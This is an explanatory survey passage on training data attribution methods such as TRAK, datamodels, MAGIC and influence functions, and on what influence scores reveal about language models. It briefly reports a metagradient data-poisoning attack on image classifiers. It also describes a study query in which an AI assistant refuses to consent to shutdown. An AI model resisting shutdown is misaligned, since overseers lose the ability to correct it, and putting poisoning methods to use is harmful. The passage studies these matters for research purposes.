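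They also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For a chosen image-caption pair, they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, which made up less than 0.5 per cent of the data, and retrained the model. The similarity between the chosen image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. It fell by 0.11 when they removed the 400 nearest neighbours instead, and by 0.04 when they removed TracIn's top 400.

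Park and colleagues picked 50 facts that a language model with 300 million parameters had learned while fine-tuning on short encyclopaedia abstracts. They took the 500 abstracts with the highest scores for each fact, about 18,000 altogether, and fine-tuned again without them. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34 percentage points. Removing about as many abstracts chosen by text search lowered it by only 10 or 12 points (the paper's text and chart give different figures). So the model didn't necessarily learn a fact from the abstracts that most resemble it.

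All this evidence concerns predictions. The individual scores from TRAK and from datamodels agree much less. Their rank correlation was 0.26 with 100 TRAK networks and 0.19 with 20, measured over the CIFAR-10 training images with a nonzero datamodel score. The correlation is low partly because the datamodel scores are noisy, but the two methods may still differ on how much a particular image contributed.

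### Where TRAK falls short

Other groups have had mixed results with TRAK. Deng and colleagues compared four families of attribution methods on image, text and music models. TRAK generally had the highest LDS for neural networks, while influence functions did well for linear models. None of the methods they tried, including TRAK, predicted leave-one-out effects in neural networks better than random scores. Noise in leave-one-out retraining may explain that result better than any flaw in TRAK. Their comparison didn't include EK-FAC.

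*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attribution scores could find mislabelled training examples. TRAK with ten networks did about as well as a random order, which gives an area under the curve of 0.5. It scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on all four datasets, whereas TracIn reached 0.70 on CIFAR-10. However, Deng and colleagues rate TRAK as much better than random at finding mislabelled examples for neural networks.

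The two tests measure different things. Deng and colleagues ranked examples by self-influence. Ley and colleagues ranked them by their effect on performance and checked the lowest scores first. They also suspect that ten networks were too few, but they didn't train more because TRAK was already the slowest method in their comparison. It took 4,947 seconds on QNLI, compared with 1,743 for TracIn.

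TRAK also needs a differentiable model, and its accuracy depends on how well the tangent approximates the network. TRAK's features are the gradients at the end of training, so it doesn't model how the network's internal features form early in training. Park and colleagues think this could account for some of its remaining error. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, predicted the effects of removing data far more accurately than TRAK.

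### Training smaller models

Another way to save compute is to measure the effects of data on a small model and assume they carry over to a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025) tested this assumption with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained a model of each size on ten different datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by selection methods. Then they measured the losses on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that gave the small models lower losses did the same for the largest.

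The number of training tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 57 million parameters is 13 times smaller than the largest one and takes about 175 times less compute, but its losses correlated highly with those of the largest model on most test sets. The smallest models, which have 40 million parameters and take 370 times less compute, also agreed with the largest on four test sets. The agreement was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering datasets.

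A small model can help predict a large model's losses even when it can't do the task. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text, some of the small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large model. This makes sense because the loss reflects small changes in the probability of the right answer, even when the model still ranks another answer higher.

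But ten datasets give only ten points for each correlation, and different sources differ far more than two random halves of the same source. Small and large models could rank sources similarly but rank individual documents differently. Khaddaj and colleagues found some sign of this within the test sets, where the small models predicted the large model's losses on individual examples well for most of HellaSwag but less well for SQuAD.

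They used image classifiers to test attribution to single training examples. They computed TRAK scores from small networks and used them to predict the outputs of the largest network after retraining. On ImageNet, the LDS fell from 0.21 to no lower than 0.19, even when the scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller.

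These scores are already low, so the test shows only that the small networks preserve the effects TRAK can detect in a large one. A more accurate method might detect effects that differ between small and large networks. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could show a different trade-off between size and accuracy.

For a regression-based datamodel of a language model, the saving is smaller than the compute per run suggests. A small model trains on fewer tokens, so each run includes fewer of the candidate documents. The run with 57 million parameters takes 175 times less compute than the largest one, but it also covers 13 times less text. To include each document in the same number of runs, a researcher would need 13 times as many of them, and the total saving would be only about a factor of 13. (Each document is also a larger share of a smaller training set, so its effect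 may be easier to detect.)

### Scoring groups instead of examples

Often nobody needs a score for each example. A company deciding whether to renew a supplier's data licence, for instance, needs only one score for what that supplier's data contributes. A datamodel for groups works like an ordinary one, except that each random subset includes or leaves out whole groups.

The number of runs then depends on the number of groups. With 500 groups of 100 images, 3,000 runs give about as much noise in the predictions as 300,000 runs do for 50,000 separate images. On CIFAR-10, this would take about 14 hours on one A100 instead of 59 days. If the images in a group have similar effects, those effects add up while the noise from the seed stays the same, so even fewer runs may be enough.

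How much detail this loses depends on the grouping. Take the four training images again, with the duplicate planes A and B, the bird C that lowers the margin and the irrelevant frog D. Here are two ways to form pairs, with the scores that best fit the margins over all four combinations of groups:

| Groups | Scores | Largest prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D | 4; −2 | 0 |
| A and C; B and D | 0; 2 | 1 |

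Grouping the two planes together makes the linear datamodel exact, because the redundancy is now inside a group. But the bird and the frog share a score of −2, so we can't tell that the frog is irrelevant. The other grouping is worse because A and C both matter, but their effects cancel on average, so the pair gets a score of 0.

Leaving out one group of training examples at a time takes one training run per group, plus one on the full data. Ley and colleagues apply grouping to influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, which use gradients. They compute a single gradient of the group's total loss instead of one gradient per example. If the group fits in one batch, this takes roughly as long as computing the gradient for a single example, and they report speedups of 10 to 50 times.

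They tried several ways of forming groups, and clustering examples by the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the network's final layer worked best. With this clustering, every example in the most important group of 64 had a positive individual score, while the most important random group was about half positive and half negative. Using the clustered groups, they removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data, starting with the most important groups, and retrained. Test accuracy fell by about the same amount for groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64.

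Larger groups sometimes lost the information altogether. Ley and colleagues used one version of influence functions to look for wrong labels in QNLI, and the area under the curve was 0.667 for single examples, 0.684 for groups of 16, and 0.508 for groups of 256. But with TracIn on CIFAR-10, the area stayed at about 0.70 for every group size, and the time fell from 558 seconds to 24.

Grouping even seemed to help when the least important 75 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data was deleted. The retrained model had a test accuracy of 87.5 per cent using TracIn scores for groups of 1,024, compared with 74.4 per cent using individual scores. But neither kind of score was compared with random deletion. On a credit dataset with two classes, deletion by individual scores left models with accuracies as low as 42.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing. So the individual scores may have been harmful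 for this purpose, and large groups may have diluted the harm.

### Choosing training data

*DsDm* selects a training subset of a given size to minimize the loss on a target task. A linear datamodel makes this easy because each document can be scored separately. The method averages each candidate document's TRAK-based scores over a sample of questions from the task, with the loss as the output, and keeps the documents with the lowest averages, which should reduce the loss most.

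The models with 125 million parameters were tested on four target tasks, including SQuAD and a set of algorithm problems. On every task, models trained on the selected data improved more than those trained on random data, and at least matched a larger model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Two common selection methods, which look for text that resembles the task, didn't consistently beat random selection.

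The chosen documents often didn't resemble the task. For SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, many contained questions and answers in some other format. For two other tasks, many looked like nonsense. Some of the documents that ranked worst for SQuAD also contained questions and answers, so a person filtering by eye would probably have kept them, but training on them gave worse results than training on random data.

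*DsDm* selected data for three varied tasks together to improve performance on tasks that weren't known in advance, then tested the models on other benchmarks. At sizes up to 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on the selected data performed as well as models trained on random data with twice the compute. The gain was smaller than on the target tasks.

Sorting by additive scores ignores overlap between documents, and the selected subset is very different from the random subsets that a datamodel describes. These results come from models trained on the selected data, so they show that the ranking was useful despite both problems, but not that it found the best subset.

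Smaller models can produce the scores here too. Khaddaj and colleagues used the same selection method to choose data for a 760-million-parameter model, with scores from models as small as 125 million parameters. Every set of scores led to much better results than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the scoring model used a quarter of the final model's compute.

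## What is gained by differentiating through the whole training run?

Differentiating through the whole training run gives the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training example. It doesn't assume that training reached a unique minimum, and it needs no inverse Hessian. In several experiments, its predictions of the effect of deleting a few random examples matched the results of retraining almost perfectly. But each query takes as much computation as several training runs, and the scores describe only one run. The method also fails if small changes to the data have erratic effects on training.

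### Training as a chain of updates

Let sₜ be the state of training after t steps, meaning the parameters and anything else the optimiser remembers. Each step applies an update, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w), where w is the vector of example weights. Example i affects a step directly only if it is in that step's batch. Later steps then start from a slightly different state and pass the change on. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final output is a sum over the steps:

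∂f/∂wᵢ = Σₜ (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂wᵢ)

The right-hand factor is the weight's direct effect on step t, and the left-hand factor is the effect of the resulting state on the final output through the remaining steps. Researchers use the term metagradient for this derivative and any other derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training.

Suppose gradient descent trains a parameter θ for two steps, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.25. Both steps use the sum of the losses on two examples, A with loss ½(θ − 4)² and B with loss ½(θ − 2)². At the first step, the gradients are −4 for A and −2 for B, so θ moves to 1.5. At the second step, the gradients are −2.5 and −0.5, so θ moves to 2.25. The query is θ itself.

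The direct effect of A's weight is 0.25 × 4 = 1 at the first step and 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 at the second. But if θ is slightly higher after the first step, both gradients rise by the same amount, and the second step removes half of the increase (2 × 0.25). A's total influence is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.625 = 1.125, and B's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.375.

| Effect on θ | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
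| Measured by retraining without the example | 1.375 | 0.5 |
| Derivative through both steps | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Influence function at θ = 2.25 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

The influence function gets the sign wrong for B. At 2.25, B's gradient pulls θ down towards 2, but during the run B only pulled θ up. With enough steps, θ would converge to 3 and B's effect would be negative. The derivative through both steps gets both signs right, but it is still a straight-line estimate. It does not account for the fact that removing A also removes A's share of the pull-back at the second step, which makes the measured effect larger.

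### Leaving out the later steps

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts each example's direct effects but leaves out how later steps change them. At each step, it multiplies the learning rate by the inner product of the query's gradient and the example's gradient. This approximates how much the example's part of the update changed the query's loss at that step. To save work, people usually compute it at only a few saved checkpoints. In the two-step case, TracIn gives 1.625 for A and 0.625 for B. Both are too large because the second step undoes half of the first. The gap widens in a longer run. If each step halves an earlier change, only 0.1 per cent of that change is left after ten steps, but TracIn still counts all of it.

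In-Run Data Shapley, which Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides the change in the query's loss at each step among the examples in the batch. Each example's share is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much the example adds over every sequence in which the batch could be assembled. To first order, the examples' contributions add up, so the sequence makes no difference and each share is TracIn's inner product, computed at every step. A second-order version corrects for overlap between examples in the same batch. Neither version follows an update's effect through later steps. The calculation happens during training, so the queries must be chosen beforehand.

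SOURCE, an algorithm from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), does include the later steps, but approximately. It divides training into a few segments and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, treats the gradients and the curvature as stationary and independent within each one. The sum over steps then becomes a geometric series. For K steps with learning rate η, it multiplies the gradient in a direction of curvature σ by

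(1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ) / σ

For steep directions this factor is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. For flat directions it approaches ηK, because the parameters had no time to move further. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the factor for a direction of curvature 0.001 is 95 instead of 1,000, so the limited length of training acts much like damping. Treating the two-step run as one segment with averaged gradients gives 1.22 for A and 0.47 for B, both with the correct sign.

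SOURCE can estimate the curvature with EK-FAC, so it needs far less computation than following every training step. It worked better than earlier attribution methods on a varied set of tasks, especially for networks that hadn't converged or had gone through several stages of training.

### MAGIC and the backward pass

MAGIC (Metagradient-based Attribution via Ground-truth Influence Computation) computes the sum exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom do this by going through training in reverse:

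1. Train the model. Let Δ be the gradient of the query's output with respect to the final state.
2. Reload the state from just before the last step, along with that step's batch.
3. Multiply Δ by the derivative of the update with respect to the example weights, and add the results to the scores of the examples in the batch.
4. Multiply Δ by the derivative of the update with respect to the state. This is the new Δ, for the state one step earlier.
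5. Repeat for each earlier step until the start of training.

In the two-step case, Δ starts at 1. The last step adds 0.625 to A's score and 0.125 to B's, and Δ becomes 0.5. The first step then adds 0.5 × 1 to A's score and 0.5 × 0.5 to B's.

One backward pass scores every training example, because it carries only a single vector, Δ, the size of the training state. Forward differentiation would have to carry a separate vector of that size for each example.

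Differentiating through the run requires its states in reverse order, which is difficult because they take so much storage. For a model with a billion parameters, the Adam optimiser keeps two extra numbers per parameter, so one state takes 12 gigabytes and 1,000 of them take 12 terabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids storing them all with an algorithm called REPLAY. If training is deterministic, any state can be recovered by rerunning from an earlier one. REPLAY splits the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It reruns the last segment, splitting it in the same way, and repeats this on the last of the smaller segments until it has k consecutive states in memory. It then differentiates through those states, deletes them and moves to the preceding stretch.

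For T steps, this stores on the order of k log_k T states and goes through training 1 + log_k T times. With 1,024 steps, the choices look like this, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | States stored | Passes through training | Storage for a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every state | 1,024 | 1 | 12 TB |
| REPLAY, k = 32 | 64 | 3 | 0.8 TB |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 20 | 11 | 0.24 TB |

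These figures leave out the backward pass. Each step of that pass differentiates through a gradient calculation, which takes two to three times as many operations as the calculation itself. Ilyas and Engstrom put the total compute for one query in practice at three to five times that of training the model.

### Training has to be smooth

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same as the weights change. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the metagradients were infinite, and the rest were mostly unhelpful. They therefore devised a smoothness test that needs only three training runs: one on the original data, one after a small change to the data, and one after twice that change. The test scores each parameter +1 if it moved in the same direction both times and −1 if it didn't, then averages the scores, weighted by how far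 each parameter moved overall.

Suppose one parameter moves by +0.03 and then +0.02, while another moves by +0.02 and then −0.01. Their overall movements are 0.05 and 0.01. The second is subtracted because that parameter reversed direction, so the score is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.06, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means that every parameter kept moving in the same direction.

Standard training of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 did badly on this test. It helped to widen the layers, change the batch size, scale down the network's final outputs, and move batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, to before the non-linear functions. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

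For language models, Adam is one source of trouble because it divides by the square root of a running average v of squared gradients. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 when v is 10⁻¹². Adding 10⁻⁶ to v inside the root reduces the derivative to about 500. Ilyas and Engstrom used this constant when fine-tuning Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters. They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training first can make the rest of the run smooth enough, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

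An auditor can't change how an existing model was trained, but could train a smooth version and attribute its predictions instead. A data-poisoning experiment suggests that some of the results would carry over. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in ways meant to damage a smoothly trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent. The same images lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. That drop is smaller, but the best earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one point. However, the effect of deliberately harmful images carries over more easily than a ranking of 50,000 ordinary ones.

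### How well the derivative predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random parts of the training set and retraining with the same initialisation and data order. With 1 per cent removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, while two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on about 270,000 instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than guessing.

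MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them to fit on the same plots.

The LDS falls as more data is removed, in tests of removals of up to 20 per cent. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a somewhat different ResNet-9, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. The score falls because the derivative is correct at the full dataset but less accurate further from it, and no additive method can capture that nonlinearity. In the two-step run, for example, removing both examples leaves θ at 0, a group effect of 2.25, but the two derivatives add up to only 1.5.

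How fast the predictions get worse depends on the task. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 passages from short children's stories, MAGIC scored above 0.99 at both 1 and 5 per cent. The fine-tuning lasted only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so the model's response to the data probably stayed almost linear.

### Longer runs and other training recipes

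These results come from fairly short training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run had 600 steps, and Chen and colleagues' had 2,000. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tests MAGIC on language models trained from scratch for tens of thousands of steps. The training data was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic, and the queries were arithmetic problems with an order of operations (addition, then multiplication) that never appeared in training.

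Attribution over the full run of 30,518 steps failed on a model with 86 million parameters. The length of Δ grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step backwards. At that rate, a number that starts near 1 exceeds the largest value that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps, and 44.7 per cent of the scores weren't finite. When Lee and colleagues capped the length of Δ, all the scores were finite but still didn't predict the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained models for each, neither differed clearly from zero.

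They then restarted from saved checkpoints and attributed only a short stretch of further training. For the smaller model, the results depended heavily on the settings:

| Steps | Text blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

For a model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across four stretches of 100 steps with 512 blocks each. It was lowest in the stretch when the model began to solve the test problems.

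Smaller batches also seemed to lower the LDS, which was 0.08 at 64 blocks per step. But most of the small-batch runs also had more steps, and Lee and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the two effects. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, since MAGIC worked on Chen and colleagues' 2,000-step image run and failed here after 400. The constant inside Adam's square root also mattered. At zero the scores weren't finite, and at 10⁻⁶ the LDS was 0.96. At 10⁻⁴ the model learned no arithmetic, though it had solved 189 of 200 test problems with ordinary training. So for this model, none of the settings both let it learn and gave usable scores for the full run.

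Within the short stretches, following the later steps clearly helped. On the same retrained models, the plain inner product of gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. TracIn, which sums these products over several checkpoints, might do better than this one-checkpoint version. Lee and colleagues also tried SOURCE, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit before finishing its first segment.

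### Was the comparison fair?

The test in MAGIC suits its own method. The retrained models share the original's seed, and removing an example only sets its weight to zero, so every other example stays in the same batch at the same step. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing an example in this same setting, while TRAK estimates the average effect over many seeds.

How much this handicaps TRAK depends on how much the effects of examples differ between runs. Lee and colleagues scored identical text blocks in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser, and found that the rankings hardly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.00 to 0.08 between seeds. If each score is the sum of a part common to all runs and an unrelated part specific to one run, a correlation of 0.08 means that 8 per cent of the variance is common. Even a perfect estimate of the common part would then have a correlation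 of only √0.08, or 0.28, with the effects in a single run. These were short stretches of language-model training, and image classifiers may be more consistent. But the calculation shows that an LDS of 0.25 under a fixed seed isn't by itself evidence that TRAK fails at its own task.

Averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds would also estimate the average effect, but Ilyas and Engstrom didn't test this, and it might take a lot of computation. With 8 per cent of the variance in scores shared across seeds, the average over about 50 runs would have a correlation of 0.9 with the true average effect. Each backward pass takes as much computation as three to five training runs, so one query would take as much as 150 to 250 training runs.

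Broad categories of data were much more consistent than single blocks. Across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of blocks about twice as often as expected from their share of the data. A category can appear in both groups because some of its blocks strongly lower the loss and others strongly raise it. To measure the overall benefit of each category, Lee and colleagues deleted it and continued training for eight epochs. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted random blocks. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which probably explains part of the difference.

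### The cost of many queries

For a single query, MAGIC is fast. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower. However, MAGIC has to start again for each query, while the other methods do most of their work once. For n training examples and q queries, with the number of epochs fixed, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Main work | If n doubles | If q doubles |
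|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 training runs per query | Doubles | Doubles |
| TRAK | M training runs and M(n + q) gradients | Doubles | Barely changes while q is far below n |
| EK-FAC | One curvature estimate and n + q gradients | Roughly doubles | Barely changes if queries share a pass over the data |
| Datamodels | m training runs on subsets, then one regression per query | Doubles for fixed m, up to four times if m must grow with n | Only the regressions double |

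The CIFAR-10 datamodels required 300,000 training runs on half the data, which took about as much compute as 150,000 full runs. MAGIC would use that much compute after 30,000 to 50,000 queries, fewer than the 60,000 images those datamodels cover.

Many uses need only one query, because the query can be an average loss over a whole test set. To choose training data, for example, Engstrom and colleagues compute the metagradient of the loss on a target set, add or remove copies of randomly chosen examples according to the sign of their scores, retrain, and repeat. Since they recompute the derivative after each change, they never have to extrapolate far. Gemma-2B fine-tuned on the selected data scored 42.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.2 per cent for fine-tuning on all the data.

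Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use MAGIC in *GUILD* to decide which demonstrations to collect for a robot. Their query is the robot's loss on a few demonstrations from the place where it will work. They average the scores of each task's demonstrations, collect more for the task with the best average, and then recompute the scores, because extra demonstrations of a task become less useful as they accumulate.

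When each query needs its own scores, Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by scoring mixtures of queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass for the sum of two queries returns the sum of their scores. Suppose there are two training examples, and the true scores are (2, 0) for one query and (1, 1) for another. A single pass for the sum returns (3, 1). Each query's scores are then approximated by the closest multiple of (3, 1), which is (1.8, 0.6) for the first query and (1.2, 0.4) for the second. Finding these multiples requires the inner product of (3, 1) with each query's unknown scores. One extra forward pass through training gives these inner products for all the queries, by computing how the final parameters would move if the example weights changed in the direction (3, 1).

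Their two algorithms differ in which mixtures they choose. MAGE tries to recover the whole table of scores with the smallest total squared error, so it concentrates on queries with large scores. On CIFAR-10, the largest quarter of 1,000 queries accounted for 99 per cent of the squared total, and MAGE recovered those almost exactly while learning little about the smallest quarter. SPELL divides each query by an estimate of the size of its scores, so that all queries count about equally, as they do in the LDS. The LDS for 500 queries was:

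| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |

SPELL beats random mixtures, which scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with 50 passes and 1 per cent removed. It uses a tenth of MAGIC's backward passes but is less than half as accurate as MAGIC. Choosing better mixtures would recover only some of the lost accuracy. Even when Chen and colleagues chose them using the full table of true scores, which nobody would have in practice, 50 passes reached only 0.39, because the queries depend on the training data in too many different ways for 50 measurements to capture.

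Chen and colleagues didn't compare SPELL with TRAK or EK-FAC. Ilyas and Engstrom report 0.25 for existing methods on CIFAR-10. They used a different ResNet-9 and different queries, but their figure suggests that SPELL's lead with 50 passes may be modest. Those passes take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, not counting the forward passes.

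## What do influence scores show about language models?

Influence scores suggest that most outputs of a language model depend slightly on many training passages, and that in larger models these passages resemble the output more in meaning than in wording. The studies that found this didn't check it by retraining, because pretraining a large model even once takes too much compute. Researchers have retrained small models and fine-tuned ones, and in those tests the scores usually identified relevant data but also missed a lot of it. Simple word matching sometimes found more.

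### The first look inside large models

Grosse and colleagues published the first detailed account in 2023, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each query pairs a prompt with a completion, and they study the model's loss on the completion. They drew the candidate sequences from the TF-IDF shortlist and the unfiltered part of the pretraining data described earlier.

In one query, a person tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences all share short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but are otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One is about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence comes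 from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another describes a man close to death in a desert. Both share few words with the query but have a similar theme.

Grosse and colleagues saw the same move towards abstraction in queries about programming, mathematics and role-playing, and across languages. They judged this largely by reading the top sequences, and readers who look for a common theme are more likely to find one. Still, the reader's imagination is unlikely to explain the contrast between the bishops and Hal examples.

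They also found that influence has a heavy tail, with a few sequences scoring far above the rest, but that the total is spread over many sequences. They take this spread as evidence that the model doesn't usually produce its outputs by reciting a handful of memorised passages. The inference is uncertain because influence functions can give low scores to memorised examples, whose gradients are close to zero.

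The most surprising result is that influence depends on word order. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and the completion is "Ouagadougou". A training sentence that names the country before the city could have a large influence on this query, but one that names the city first would have almost none. A person would learn the same fact from either sentence, but a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so the second sentence trains it to produce the country's name from the city's.

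For role-playing queries like the one about shutdown, the most influential sequences mostly show or describe similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model is imitating such texts and not planning in any sophisticated way. However, they computed influence only for pretrained models, while the assistant in these dialogues was a fine-tuned model, so the scores don't include any effect of fine-tuning.

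"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" tests its estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the finished model would shift if a training example were given more weight while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed roughly fixed. The paper says that it didn't test how well the PBRF captures training itself, and that the PBRF probably misses large changes such as the formation of new circuits. The findings about abstraction and word order therefore describe small adjustments to a trained model. They may also be true of how the model learned, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

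### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) removed one limit of that study by searching an entire pretraining corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text with 160 billion tokens. They stored a compressed gradient for every passage, which took 87 terabytes for the largest model.

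Their task was fact tracing, which means finding the training text behind a factual answer. They chose 5,415 facts, such as the country where a certain college is located, and wrote prompts that the model should complete with the right name. One experiment searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which about 2.5 on average were known to state each fact. The other searched all of C4, where a separate language model judged whether a passage supported the fact. (On a sample checked by hand, about one in eight of its judgements was wrong.)

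A search can succeed by finding passages that state the fact or passages that make the model more likely to produce it. Chang and colleagues measured the first kind of success with the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. If that passage comes first for one query, fourth for another, and never appears for a third, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42.

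For the second, they couldn't retrain, so they took the finished model, trained it for a single extra step on a retrieved passage, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They averaged this over the top ten passages for each query. The comparison included BM25, a standard formula for matching words, and Gecko, which compares texts by their embeddings:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 |
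|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko, which don't use the model, were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. But training on the passages TrackStar selected raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's, and also more than training on sentences known to state the fact.

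That last comparison favours gradient methods. To a first approximation, a training step on one passage changes the query's loss in proportion to the inner product of their two gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by a corrected version of that product. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage once more at the end, not the effect of leaving it out of training, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* showed how much rankings by these two effects can differ. So TrackStar finds passages that make the answer more likely when the finished model is trained on them again, but it is an open question whether the model learned the answer from them.

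TRAK's score also depended on how many sentences it had to search. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, similar to earlier reports, when it had to pick the right sentence from among about 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to TRAK's use of margins instead of losses and its lack of normalisation. On C4, a version of TrackStar without its Hessian correction scored 0.252 with gradients scaled to unit length. Without the scaling, it scored 0.003 and often retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

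For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent mentioned at least part of one of the names. Many of the passages that did not state the fact suggest that the model was guessing from associations. When it correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Some results were noise, such as a podcast about comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

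The overlap between influential passages and passages that state the fact grew with model size and amount of training. This fits the move towards abstraction that Grosse and colleagues saw. Chang and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on text that supports their answers.

They also searched for passages behind 1,592 of the largest model's answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5 per cent of them, the top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct. For example, the benchmark lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model answered "actor", but he is both.

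In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with reasoning in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that reasoning depends on text that shows how to carry out a kind of procedure. For factual questions, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Ruis and colleagues searched only a small part of the pretraining data, for fewer than 100 outputs. When a supporting document is missing from the top 500, researchers cannot tell without retraining whether it had little effect or the method overlooked it.

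### Taking the data out and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these possibilities, in models small enough to train repeatedly. They choose a property, for instance a grammatical construction, and proceed in three steps:

1. Find every training sentence with the property and set it aside.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
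3. Compute influence scores for these items in the full model, and check whether the sentences from step 1 rank near the top.

The second step confirms that the model needed the removed sentences as a group, which neither of the larger studies could do.

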